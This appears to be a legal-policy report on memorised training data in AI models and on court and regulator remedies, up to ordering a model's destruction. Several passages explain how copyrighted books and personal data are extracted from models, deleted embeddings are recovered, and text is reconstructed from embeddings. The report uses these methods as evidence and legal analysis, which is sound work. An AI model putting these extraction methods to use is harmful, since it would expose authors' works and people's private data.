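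The standard test splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix. The researcher prompts the model with the prefix and checks whether it continues with the exact suffix. Older studies recorded a simple yes or no. However, a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated how likely the exact suffix was. With 50 tokens of prefix and 50 of suffix, the probability is:

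p = P(t51 | t1…t50) × P(t52 | t1…t51) × … × P(t100 | t1…t99)

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given all the tokens before it. Even if the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the chance of getting all fifty in a row is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a suffix as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or about one success in a thousand attempts. They could calculate p without repeated attempts, because a single pass of the text through the model yields all fifty probabilities.

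To test a whole book, the researchers took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character. This produced about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix.

They also had to rule out lucky guesses, so they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 models on novels published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. In one of these, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, every probability was at least a trillion times lower than the threshold, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations. When they tried to extract Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books, they got only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech. A claimant should therefore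 test passages that appear nowhere else, because a model can reproduce a famous quotation even if its developer never had the claimant's book.

### What the tests found

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 openly released models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had used for training. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised a few books almost entirely. The figures below cover three models trained on Books3, and compare *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

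| Model | Book | Coverage at a probability of 1% or more | Coverage at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

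The test supplies a fresh prefix from the real text each time, so high coverage alone does not show that a user could get the whole book. To test this, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it produced nearly the whole book.

Average memorisation rates can hide individual books that a model has memorised almost in full. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, which a defendant could cite to argue that memorisation is a rare fault. But it had also memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. A court therefore needs evidence about the particular work and the particular model. The *Harry Potter* result could not have supported Kadrey's claim about his own books, or a claim by the publisher of *Harry Potter* against the developer of Pythia, a different model.

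A low score does not prove that the weights are free of the material either. The test counts only exact matches of 50 tokens, and Cooper and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. They add that later work often recovered nearly exact versions of borderline passages at the first attempt. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which anyone can calculate from openly released weights but a company may not disclose for a commercial chatbot. Other methods do work on commercial models. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted four whole books, including *Harry Potter* and *1984*, almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

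### The rulings in Munich and London

Courts in Munich and London reached different answers about whether a model contains copies. The table draws on Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026) for the OpenAI case, Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI* (2025) for the Getty case, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) for the Suno case and the status of all three appeals. GEMA is the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists.

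| Case | Model | Evidence about the weights | Holding | Relief | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich, 11 November 2025 | ChatGPT | Song lyrics in its outputs; scientific literature on memorisation | The weights embody the lyrics, so they reproduce them | Injunction and damages | Under appeal in August 2026 |
| GEMA v Suno, Munich, 31 July 2026 | Suno's music generator, versions 3.5 and 4 | Outputs that recognisably resembled six songs | The models contain reproductions of the songs | Injunction, disclosure, and damages still to be fixed | Not final in August 2026 |
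| Getty v Stability AI, London, 4 November 2025 | Stable Diffusion, an image generator | Getty did not claim that the weights held its pictures | The model is not an "infringing copy" | None for copyright | Hearing listed for 10 November 2026 |

#### How GEMA proved its case against Suno

Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs, which included "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA prompted the models with each song's title, lyrics and style but specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. It entered identical prompts between four and 176 times, depending on the song, and documented the outputs that sounded most like the originals. Suno argued that its weights held only mathematical patterns and that GEMA had narrowed its prompts to force a match. The court rejected both arguments. It considered the matches too long and complex to be chance, according to Morrison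 Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. It also held that a song fixed in the weights is a reproduction if technical means can make it perceptible, even if it is not stored as a separate audio file.

GEMA's method resembles the prefix test, except that people judged how similar the tunes were and GEMA selected the closest ones. One match in 176 attempts would be a rate of about 0.6%, above the 0.1% that Cooper and colleagues required for exact text. The comparison is loose because two tunes are far more likely to be similar by accident than fifty tokens are to match. Anyone preparing similar evidence should keep every output, including the failures, and run the same kind of prompt for songs that were not in the training data. Morrison Foerster expects one focus of any appeal to be the finding that GEMA's prompts were simple and open-ended.

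The court considered the European exception that allows companies to copy works for text and data mining. It accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes while preparing training data, but held that it does not cover a song that remains in the weights, because keeping the song serves no further analysis. On this reasoning, a developer that obtained and prepared its data lawfully could still end up with an unlawful model. Suno could not rely on the exception in any case, because it had bypassed YouTube's technical protection to obtain the recordings.

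#### Why Getty lost

Getty Images licenses photographs, and Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on some of them. Getty's original claims were broader than the one the court decided. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It dropped its claim about infringing outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had allegedly produced them. According to the judgment, as quoted in Wiggin (2025), blocking the prompts had "substantially achieved" the relief Getty wanted.

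Getty still had a claim that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into Britain. It argued that the weights did not have to contain its pictures, because it was enough that making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible file can be an infringing article, but held that "an infringing copy must be a copy".

The judge relied partly on unchallenged expert evidence that the training dataset was about 220 terabytes and the weights only 3.44 gigabytes. That leaves less than two bytes for each of the billions of images, so the weights cannot store them all. They may still store some, just as Llama 3.1 70B memorised *1984* despite low average memorisation across Books3. She also found that early versions of Stable Diffusion often generated watermarks because of memorisation and overfitting, according to A&O Shearman's *AI models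 trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. That finding supported a limited ruling for Getty on trade marks, not copyright.

The London and Munich rulings therefore conflict less than their outcomes suggest. GEMA tried to prove that particular songs were in the weights, whereas Getty did not try to prove that any of its pictures were. A claimant in London who could extract a particular photograph from a model would raise a question that Smith did not decide.

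Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). The appeal again concerns how Stability made the model, so it will not settle whether the weights contain copies. Carpmaels & Ransford think Getty has a good argument. The statute says that an imported article is "also" an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed. They compare the training images to the ingredients of a cake, which are essential even though nobody can get them back out.

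The appeal matters for any developer that hopes to keep its model by removing the disputed works from the weights, a process called unlearning that a later section explains. Smith reasoned that an article stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy. On her view, successful unlearning would make the weights lawful. If Getty's interpretation wins, unlearning might not help, because it cannot change how the developer made the model.

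Even a win for Getty would affect only the weights that people download in Britain, as Taylor Wessing (2025) points out. Stability could still offer Stable Diffusion to British users from servers abroad, because no weights would enter the country.

#### Whether the rulings require deletion

As reported, neither Munich judgment orders a model to be deleted or retrained. The injunction against Suno bars it from reproducing the songs for training or within the model, performing them publicly by offering the service, and infringing the rights in their distribution. It also bars Suno from training on the songs in the United States, after the German court applied American law and rejected fair use.

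The ban on reproduction within the model goes further than a duty to block outputs. A filter could stop users from generating "Daddy Cool", but the song would still be in the weights, where the court found it had been reproduced. To comply, Suno could delete versions 3.5 and 4, replace them with models trained without the songs, or try to remove the songs by unlearning. It might also move the weights out of Germany, since the court based this part of its ruling on copies stored on German servers, but the models would still exist. A claimant that wants a model destroyed should therefore ask for destruction expressly.

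A developer can also obtain a licence, which can make a memorised copy lawful without changing any weights. Within three weeks of the judgment, Suno announced a licensing deal with the music company BMG, though it is not clear whether the deal covers any of the six songs.

The European Union's top court may narrow the possible outcomes. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Law360 interpreted this to mean that developers should stop their systems from reproducing news articles. Developers could do that by filtering outputs, without deleting a model.

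### The power to destroy under American copyright law

The US Copyright Act, 17 U.S.C. § 503(b), allows a court to order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies in its final judgment. The court can order the same for plates, moulds, masters and "other articles by means of which such copies" can be reproduced. Cooper and colleagues note that courts have used copyright law to order the destruction of bootleg DVDs, and could do the same with an infringing model.

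Under this wording, a claimant could argue that the weights are themselves an infringing copy, as GEMA did in Munich, or that they are like a printing plate, because people can use them to make infringing copies. The second argument could work even if the weights are not legally a copy, but the claimant would have to prove that the model had produced infringing text or images. In either case, the word "may" in the statute leaves the decision to the judge, who could choose something short of destruction.

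American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of the works it memorised. Lemley and Cooper report that courts have generally rejected a broader theory, that a model is an unlawful derivative of everything in its training data. The US Copyright Office has argued that anything contained in the weights is a copy, because weights are fixed in a tangible medium, but it cited no case for this. Lemley and Cooper think courts applying current law will most likely find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy.

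On that test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Llama 1 65B would be harder to judge, because about a quarter of *Harry Potter* is extractable at a probability of 1% or more. A judge would have to decide how many attempts still count as easy and how much of the book must be extractable. The researchers chose their threshold of one in a thousand to rule out chance, not to measure harm to an author, so it doesn't settle either question.

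A finding of fair use would block destruction on the first route, because section 503(b) covers only copies that violate the owner's rights. In 2025 two courts in California held that training language models on books was fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The *Kadrey* court stressed that the plaintiffs had offered little evidence of harm to their market. A court in Delaware rejected fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, mainly because Ross was building a competing legal research service. These cases concerned the copies that developers made for training. A copy inside the weights would need a separate analysis. Cooper and colleagues argue that the fair use analysis would differ for openly released models in particular, because the developer is giving the copy to other people.

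#### What Anthropic's settlement covered

Anthropic later settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion, but the settlement gives little support for a destruction order. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the payment followed a finding that the company had stored more than seven million pirated books. The violation was therefore storing the pirated books, and the court had already held that training on books was fair use.

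The case is not a precedent for destroying a model. A remedy for keeping pirated books can require the company to delete the books but let it keep its models in service. The FTC's usual clause on affected work product would have covered the models too. In a copyright settlement, a clause on "infringing files" may not cover the weights.

### When a model contains personal data

European data protection law applies to information about identifiable people, not to anonymous information. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, whether a trained model counts as anonymous. The Board replied that December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must assess each model separately.

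Some models clearly contain personal data because they exist to provide them, such as a model that a company has fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice. For any other model, two risks have to be insignificant before it counts as anonymous:

- that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- that somebody could obtain such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident

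The assessment covers all means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The company has to support its claim of anonymity with documents.

A model that passes a copyright test could still fail this one. Copyright protects an author's expression, so a claimant generally needs to show that the model reproduces a substantial part of a work, but personal data can be as short as a name and a phone number. The Board also includes inaccurate data that the model has inferred statistically. The methods that Cooper and colleagues used on books could supply evidence, for instance by measuring how likely a model is to complete somebody's address. But the Board gives no figure for what counts as an insignificant risk, so a company cannot know in advance whether one success in a thousand attempts is too many.

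#### When an authority can order a model erased

If a company broke the law during training, the authority can fine it, temporarily restrict its processing, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. It must choose a proportionate measure, and may consider the risks to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data, and the technical and financial feasibility of the measure. It may also consider whether the company could remedy the violation another way, such as by retraining.

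Anonymity may not fully protect a model from a destruction order. If the company trained a model unlawfully but the model is truly anonymous, the Board considers that data protection law does not apply to its later use, as long as that use involves no personal data, so the unlawful training should not affect that use. But the Board also says that authorities may impose corrective measures for the training itself, and refers back to the list that includes erasing the model. Read literally, this allows an authority to order the destruction of an anonymous model. Such an order would be difficult to defend as proportionate, because the people whose data was used in training would gain little from it.

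A company that acquires a model must make its own checks, and the Board expects these to cover where the data came from and whether a court or authority has already found a violation. After such a finding, the company can hardly claim that it did not know about the violation. National law may be stricter. For example, the Board cites an Italian rule that nobody may use personal data processed in breach of data protection law.

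### South Korea's order against Alipay

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), ordered a company to destroy a model without relying on what the weights contained. The model calculated a "non-sufficient funds" score, which estimated whether a customer had enough money to cover App Store purchases. Alipay had built it for Apple using data from the Korean payment service Kakao Pay.

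Between April and July 2018, Kakao Pay sent Alipay data on about 16 million users for Alipay to build the model, according to PIPC (2025). The data included account balances, recent payments, and hashed phone numbers and email addresses, which are scrambled but can still single out a person. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day, eventually covering about 40 million people. These included everyone who used Kakao Pay on an Android phone, and fewer than a fifth of the users who had registered Kakao Pay as a payment method had Apple devices. Alipay used the data to calculate scores and update the model.

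The regulator fined Kakao Pay and Apple. It did not fine Alipay, but in January 2025 ordered it to destroy the model to "address the root cause" of the violations. Its reason was that Alipay had built the model from data that Kakao Pay had provided and transferred abroad unlawfully. It did not claim that anyone could recover a customer's balance from the weights. A European authority following the EDPB's opinion would have had to consider whether this was possible before objecting to Alipay's continued use of the model. Alipay also could not have rolled back to a clean checkpoint, since the first version already depended on unlawful data.

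The order went further than the regulator's earlier practice. The 2021 Scatter Lab case confirmed that Korean privacy law applies to training data, but IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* treats the Alipay order as the point when model deletion became real. The regulator's announcement mentions only the model. It gives no deadline and no instructions for the scores Alipay had already calculated or for any copies of the model.

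*Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reported that Kakao Pay challenged the sanctions against it and lost in the Seoul Administrative Court on 11 June 2026. The court held that users had consented to the use of their data for identification and payment, but not to its transfer or the calculation of scores. This supports the factual basis of the order against Alipay, but the court did not rule on whether the regulator could order the model's destruction.

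## Choosing between destruction and a lesser remedy

European data protection law and American copyright law both allow remedies milder than destruction. An authority or judge would first have to decide which harm the order should stop, because deletion works well against some harms but does nothing about others.

### Which harms deletion can end

A model can keep exposing personal data after the company has deleted the files it was trained on. Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorised training examples from ChatGPT, as Wilf-Townsend recounts, and language models have also disclosed names and addresses. Erasing every copy of the weights stops the model from exposing the data, but the same data may still be on a website, in a backup or in another company's model.

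Deletion can also end harmful use, but only while the company has no substitute. A model trained on unlawfully obtained medical records can predict illnesses in people whose records were not in the training data. Those predictions stop when the company deletes the model, and start again if the company licenses a similar one. An order aimed at harmful use therefore needs to ban that use as well as require deletion.

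An unfair competitive gain is harder to take back. A company that deletes a model loses the model's future earnings but keeps the customers and investment it has already attracted. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this advantage to the "head start" that a company gets by misusing a rival's trade secrets, which American courts can cancel with an injunction. They also count the money the company saved by not obtaining the data lawfully as part of the gain. Deleting the weights does not address either one, but a payment can recover the saving, and a temporary ban on selling competing products could offset the head start.

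People who have already been injured would need compensation, which a destruction order does not provide. The Rite Aid customers whom employees searched or accused of theft gained at most some protection against a repeat.

### The case for destruction

Supporters mainly defend destruction as a deterrent. A company usually takes data to build something, so if it has to delete only the data, it keeps what it built. Utsunomiya and colleagues call this a moral hazard. If the likely penalty is smaller than the price of a licence, taking the data is rational.

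Suppose a data licence costs $10 million. A company that takes the data without one has a 30% chance of being caught and paying a $5 million fine. The expected penalty is 0.3 × $5 million, or $1.5 million, so a company that cares only about money will take the data. If being caught also meant losing a model worth $40 million, the expected penalty would rise to 0.3 × $45 million, or $13.5 million, and the licence would be cheaper.

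In this example, a fine of more than about $33 million would deter the company just as well. But the regulator would have to know the price of the licence and the chance of detection to set that fine. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a large enough fine could deter as well as deletion, but he sees no reason to expect existing rules on damages to produce such sums. A company that has paid a fine may also keep using the model, unless continued use brings another fine.

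Courts can also order a model destroyed without putting a price on lost privacy, which American judges are often reluctant to do. Because of that reluctance, customers who sue a shop for selling their data in breach of its own terms may win their case and still receive nothing. Seeking destruction may also help them establish standing, the right to bring a case, even if they cannot prove a past loss, because the order concerns the future. They would still have to show that the model threatens them.

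Utsunomiya and colleagues go further, arguing that infringement is complete once a developer copies a work, so no later filter or unlearning can cure it, just as a thief who returns stolen goods has still committed theft. This argument supports liability better than it supports a particular remedy, since they concede that returning the goods may reduce the thief's punishment. They also assume that training on copyrighted works without permission is unlawful, which the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* courts did not accept. Their point about moral hazard doesn't depend on that assumption, because it applies to any data obtained unlawfully.

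### The objection to "in whole or in part"

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's usual wording a "no bad bytes" rule. He calculates that Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If OpenAI had used them unlawfully, this rule would require it to destroy the whole model, even though GPT-4 would probably write software and translate documents about as well without them. The same would be true if OpenAI had unlawfully used a single 500-word blog post.

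The analogy with disgorgement doesn't support such a rule, because a wrongdoer normally gives up only the profit attributable to the wrong. Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC's early orders were probably proportionate, since Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had built specialised tools that relied heavily on the disputed data. He worries more about private lawsuits, such as the one in which *The New York Times* has asked a court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. A regulator can decide not to seek an excessive remedy, but a private claimant with a small loss has a strong incentive to threaten one, because a company that depends on a single model will pay a great deal to keep it.

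#### Wilf-Townsend's test

His alternative relies on the principles American judges already use when deciding whether to grant an injunction. The judge would first roughly estimate the model's value and how much of it came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, destruction would probably be appropriate. Otherwise, the judge would consider whether something else justifies a disproportionate remedy.

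One such consideration is culpability. The FTC alleged that Amazon repeatedly discovered it had kept location data that Alexa customers had asked it to delete, and each time failed to fix the problem. Conduct like that could justify a harsher order. A developer that took care and relied on a supplier's false assurance has a much better claim to keep its model.

The judge would also compare the hardship to each side. Wilf-Townsend's analogy is a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. If the builder made an honest mistake and removal would be very expensive, courts usually let the building stand and award the neighbour money. They are much less lenient with a builder who knew where the boundary was. Even an honest builder has to show that the hardship is seriously unequal, because removal is the usual remedy. The judge should also consider outsiders, including businesses that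 depend on the model and other people whose data it may expose. Thousands of people may each have a claim that is significant only when added to the others.

Finally, the judge would ask whether a narrower order could stop the harm. The company might add filters, train the model further to change its answers, or use unlearning, which works imperfectly. In a copyright case, it might pay a fee each time the model produces something too similar to the protected work, and the judge could set the fee above the market price to discourage this. All of these remedies require a court to supervise technical measures that may work only most of the time. Wilf-Townsend therefore accepts that destruction may sometimes be preferable simply because it is easier to administer.

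Kaminski objects in Jotwell that the first step could bring back the problem destruction was supposed to avoid. If courts struggle to put a dollar value on a privacy harm, they may struggle just as much to decide what share of a model's value came from one dataset. Wilf-Townsend had already argued that a rough estimate will often be enough. For example, a court doesn't need an exact figure to see that John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* accounts for very little of GPT-4's value.

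### Disgorgement or recall

The share of value matters only when an order is meant to take away an unlawful gain, not when it is meant to stop a dangerous product. Rite Aid's system would have been just as dangerous to customers if every photograph in it had been lawful. For this reason, Lee treats data-based and use-based orders as "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics", in a phrase that Kaminski quotes. Her article was still forthcoming in August 2026.

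Disgorgement depends on wrongdoing, whereas a product recall depends on "a pattern of hazardous defect" and can apply even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong. Recalls also escalate, from warning labels and minor repairs to halting production and refunding buyers. For a face-recognition system, a regulator could first require warnings about false matches, then require the company to correct the model, then suspend its use, and order destruction only if all of that failed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) similarly recommends deletion and disgorgement where a company obtained data unlawfully, and prohibitions on particular features where the design is unsafe.

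Lee also points out that destruction may spare the wrongdoer and hurt someone else, because several companies may have contributed to one product. For example, a data broker might sell unlawfully collected records to a developer, which trains a general model on them, and a small firm might then fine-tune that model to summarise medical notes. If a court orders the destruction of the general model and everything derived from it, the small firm loses its product while the broker keeps its money. Lee accepts that destruction may still be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm great, but she thinks many cases will not meet that standard.

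Her point supports giving dependent firms time to switch, but it is a weaker reason to spare the model. If having many customers could protect a model from destruction, a developer would benefit from signing up as many as possible before anyone sued. A court could instead order destruction after a notice period and make the developer pay its customers' switching costs.

One alternative that Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws* is training-data attribution, which tries to estimate how much particular training examples influenced a model. Reliable estimates would help a court apply Wilf-Townsend's first step, though the examples' influence on a model's answers is not the same as their share of the model's price.

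### One dataset in two models

Suppose a company buys 9 million photographs from a photo-storage app. The app falsely claims that its users agreed to the sale, and the company doesn't check. The company uses the photographs to train a small model that identifies shoppers for retailers, and a large general model that writes, translates and describes pictures. About 3,000 businesses have built products on the large model. The large model can also name some of the people in the purchased photographs when a user uploads a picture of them. The figures below are invented.

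| | Small face model | Large general model |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the training data | 10 million | 9 billion |
| Share from the unlawful dataset | 90% | 0.1% |
| Value of the model | $20 million | $5 billion |
| Value if trained without the photographs | $4 million | $4.995 billion |
| Cost of training it again | $1 million | $200 million |

The share of value that came from the photographs is:

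(value with the photographs − value without them) ÷ value with the photographs

This is ($20 million − $4 million) ÷ $20 million, or 80%, for the small model and $5 million ÷ $5 billion, or 0.1%, for the large one. The FTC's usual wording would require the company to destroy both. Under Wilf-Townsend's test, the small model fails at the first step, and the large one would be destroyed only if culpability or hardship justified it.

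If lawful photographs cost 50 cents each, the company saved $4.5 million by using unlawful ones. Destroying the small model would cost it about 1.2 times that saving, because a lawful replacement would require $4.5 million for photographs and $1 million for training. Replacing the large model without the photographs would cost $200 million, about 44 times the saving, even before counting lost sales. If the people in the photographs won a private order to destroy the large model, they could demand almost $200 million not to enforce it, although their pictures had added only $5 million to its value.

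The company was careless but did not know that the app was deceptive, which counts against destroying the large model. If emails showed that it had known, a judge could consider destroying the model even though that would be disproportionate. A larger payment would usually be a better punishment, because it would not interrupt 3,000 other businesses.

| Remedy | Small face model | Large general model |
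|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Ends identification by this model and removes an asset built mostly on unlawful data | Ends the exposure, but costs at least $200 million and disrupts 3,000 businesses |
| Retraining | Affordable with lawful photographs; the company must also destroy the old weights | Expensive now, but much cheaper if the company leaves the photographs out of the next version it was going to train anyway |
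| Ban on use | Protects shoppers immediately, but the company still has the weights | Excessive for the whole model; a ban on naming people from pictures would address the harm |
| Output filters | Little use, because identifying people is the product's whole purpose | Can block most requests to name people, though determined users may get round them |
| Payment | Lets the company pay to continue identifying shoppers | Recovers the saving and can compensate people, but does not stop the exposure |

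For the small model, I would combine an immediate ban on use with later destruction.

 

For the large model, a judge could order a filter on requests to name people, a payment above $4.5 million, and a deadline for replacing the model with a version trained without the photographs. If the filter failed and the exposure was serious, for instance because the model named witnesses in hiding, the hardship to the people named could justify destroying the model even at a cost of $200 million.

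#### How much the valuation matters

Kaminski's objection applies to the figures in this example. To find out what the large model would be worth without the photographs, the company would have to retrain it, which is the expense the judge is trying to avoid. But even if the photographs' true share of the large model's value were fifty times the estimate, it would be only 5%. If the small model would be worth $8 million without the photographs, their share of its value would fall from 80% to 60%, which is still most of it.

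Data's share of a training set can also be a poor guide to how much it contributes to the model's value. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's performance depends disproportionately on a small amount of high-quality data. If the photographs had made possible a face-search feature worth $500 million, they would account for 10% of the large model's value but only 0.1% of its training data. Wilf-Townsend sets no percentage at which destruction becomes appropriate, so judges could easily disagree about whether a share of 30% or 40% is enough.

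Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty but may offer an easier solution. Suppose the company had trained the large model lawfully and then fine-tuned a copy on the photographs to create the face-search feature. Almost all the differences between the copy and the original would come from the photographs. The company could destroy the copy and go back to the original, and nobody would have to estimate what either model was worth.

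When a court cannot avoid a valuation, it could presume that the unlawful data produced most of the model's value unless the company proves otherwise. The company has the training records and can best run tests. Courts already use presumptions to manage difficult disgorgement calculations. A presumption here would preserve much of the simplicity that Kaminski wants to protect, while letting the developer of a very large model show that the data contributed almost nothing.

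### Rytr and orders that a regulator can undo

A regulator may later decide that its own order was a mistake. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, of offering a review generator whose "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews. Generating reviews and testimonials was one of more than 40 uses the company advertised. In December 2024 a final order banned Rytr for twenty years from advertising, marketing or selling any service that generates reviews or testimonials.

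The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025, its first action under the plan, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy. The two remaining commissioners concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation, because it did not allege that Rytr had deceived anyone or knew that customers were using the tool to deceive. They also found no evidence of substantial injury to consumers. Rytr agreed to the reversal.

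Such reversals are unusual. According to Hogan Lovells, the FTC had reopened decisions on its own initiative only a handful of times in the previous 25 years, nearly always to modify them. But the review covers all final orders, so it includes those that required companies to destroy models.

Rytr could start selling its review generator again when the FTC cancelled the order, because the order had banned a service. If the order had required Rytr to destroy a model, cancelling the order would not have restored the weights. Rytr could have trained a replacement if it still had the data and the money, but the new weights would have been different, and the company would have lost a year of sales. Likewise, the FTC could not give back the models that Paravision swore it had deleted, even if it released the company from its remaining reporting duties.

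Appeals create the same risk. If OpenAI or Suno destroyed a model to comply with the Munich rulings, winning on appeal would not restore it. A court can reduce the risk by having an independent custodian hold the only remaining copy of the weights until the appeals are over. The delay is harder to justify if anyone who stole the weights could extract personal data from them. In that case the court might have to order destruction before the appeal and require the claimant to post a bond to cover the developer's loss if the order turns out to be wrong.

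## Listing the embeddings and datasets that remain

Somebody has to find everything the order applies to, whether the court orders immediate destruction or lets a custodian keep one copy until the appeals are over. A company officer who swears that the company has deleted its affected work product relies on a list of that work product, and the statement is wrong if the list is incomplete.

### Drawing the lineage graph

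The inventory starts as a graph. Each dataset, set of weights or index is a point, and an arrow runs from it to anything the company made from it. A face-recognition company's graph might look like this:

```
Source photos
 └─> Cleaned subset (blurred and duplicate photos removed)
      ├─> Labels (who appears in each photo)
      ├─> Evaluation set (photos held back to test accuracy)
      └─> Checkpoints (trained on the subset and its labels)
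           ├─> Embeddings (of the source photos or of new ones)
           ├─> Machine labels (for photos from elsewhere)
           └─> Synthetic data (images or text the model generates)
                └─> Replacement model
```

On this graph, an item derives "in whole or in part" from the source photos if a chain of arrows of any length leads from the photos to the item. An order may not cover every such item, because it names only certain kinds. The table applies the wording of two FTC orders to the graph. The Everalbum order covers face embeddings and models, and the Rite Aid order covers "data, models, or algorithms" derived from the photos.

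| Item | Everalbum's wording | Rite Aid's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Source photos | Only those of users who had asked to leave | Yes |
| Cleaned subset and evaluation set | Unclear for everyone else's photos | Yes |
| Labels | Unclear; arguably data derived from an image of a face | Yes, if derived from the photos |
| Checkpoints | Yes | Yes |
| Embeddings of the source photos | Yes, unless the user consented | Yes |
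| Embeddings of other people, made by the model | No, if the photos came from outside the company's apps | Unclear |
| Machine labels and synthetic data | Not named | Unclear; derived from the photos only through a model |

Evaluation sets raise another difficulty. Suppose engineers trained a model on lawful photos, then used unlawful ones to decide which checkpoint to sell. The unlawful photos never changed the model's weights, but the engineers arguably developed the product "in part" with them.

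The company should build the graph from both ends. It starts with the source data and uses training scripts and job logs to find what each program produced. It also lists every storage account, database and running service and traces where the contents of each came from, which finds items that nobody registered.

Each entry in the lineage record should give the number of items, what they came from, which program produced them and when, where each copy is stored and who controls it, and which clause of the order applies. It should also note any duty to keep the items as evidence.

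### How a stored embedding identifies someone

Embedding models exist for text as well as faces, and their lists can be long. The default is 3,072 numbers in Google's *Embeddings*, the documentation for its Gemini embedding models. Software usually compares two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

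Suppose an office door system has stored (0.8, 0.6, 0) for an employee and deleted her photo. The camera photographs her again and the model computes (0.6, 0.8, 0). For a stranger it computes (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three lists have length 1, so the similarities are:

- employee: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
- stranger: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36

If the door's match threshold is 0.7, it still opens for the employee after her original photo is gone, because the system has kept her embedding. *DiffMI* (2025) reports that face-recognition systems increasingly store embeddings instead of photos, and that people cannot replace their faces as they would a stolen password.

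An attacker does not always need the model. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 158 embeddings from a database of 4,324 photos showing 158 people, then read the deleted embeddings from the disk. They named the right person 99% of the time by comparing these embeddings with the labelled ones that remained. This worked because the database still held other pictures of the same people.

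### Reconstructing text from embeddings

In 2023 John Morris and colleagues published vec2text, a method that turns embeddings back into text. The attacker runs millions of passages through the embedding model and trains a network to predict each passage from its embedding. A second network embeds the prediction, compares the result with the original embedding and revises the wording, repeating these steps several times. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) contrasts this repeated correction with earlier methods, which could not reconstruct a whole text in a single step. In its best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

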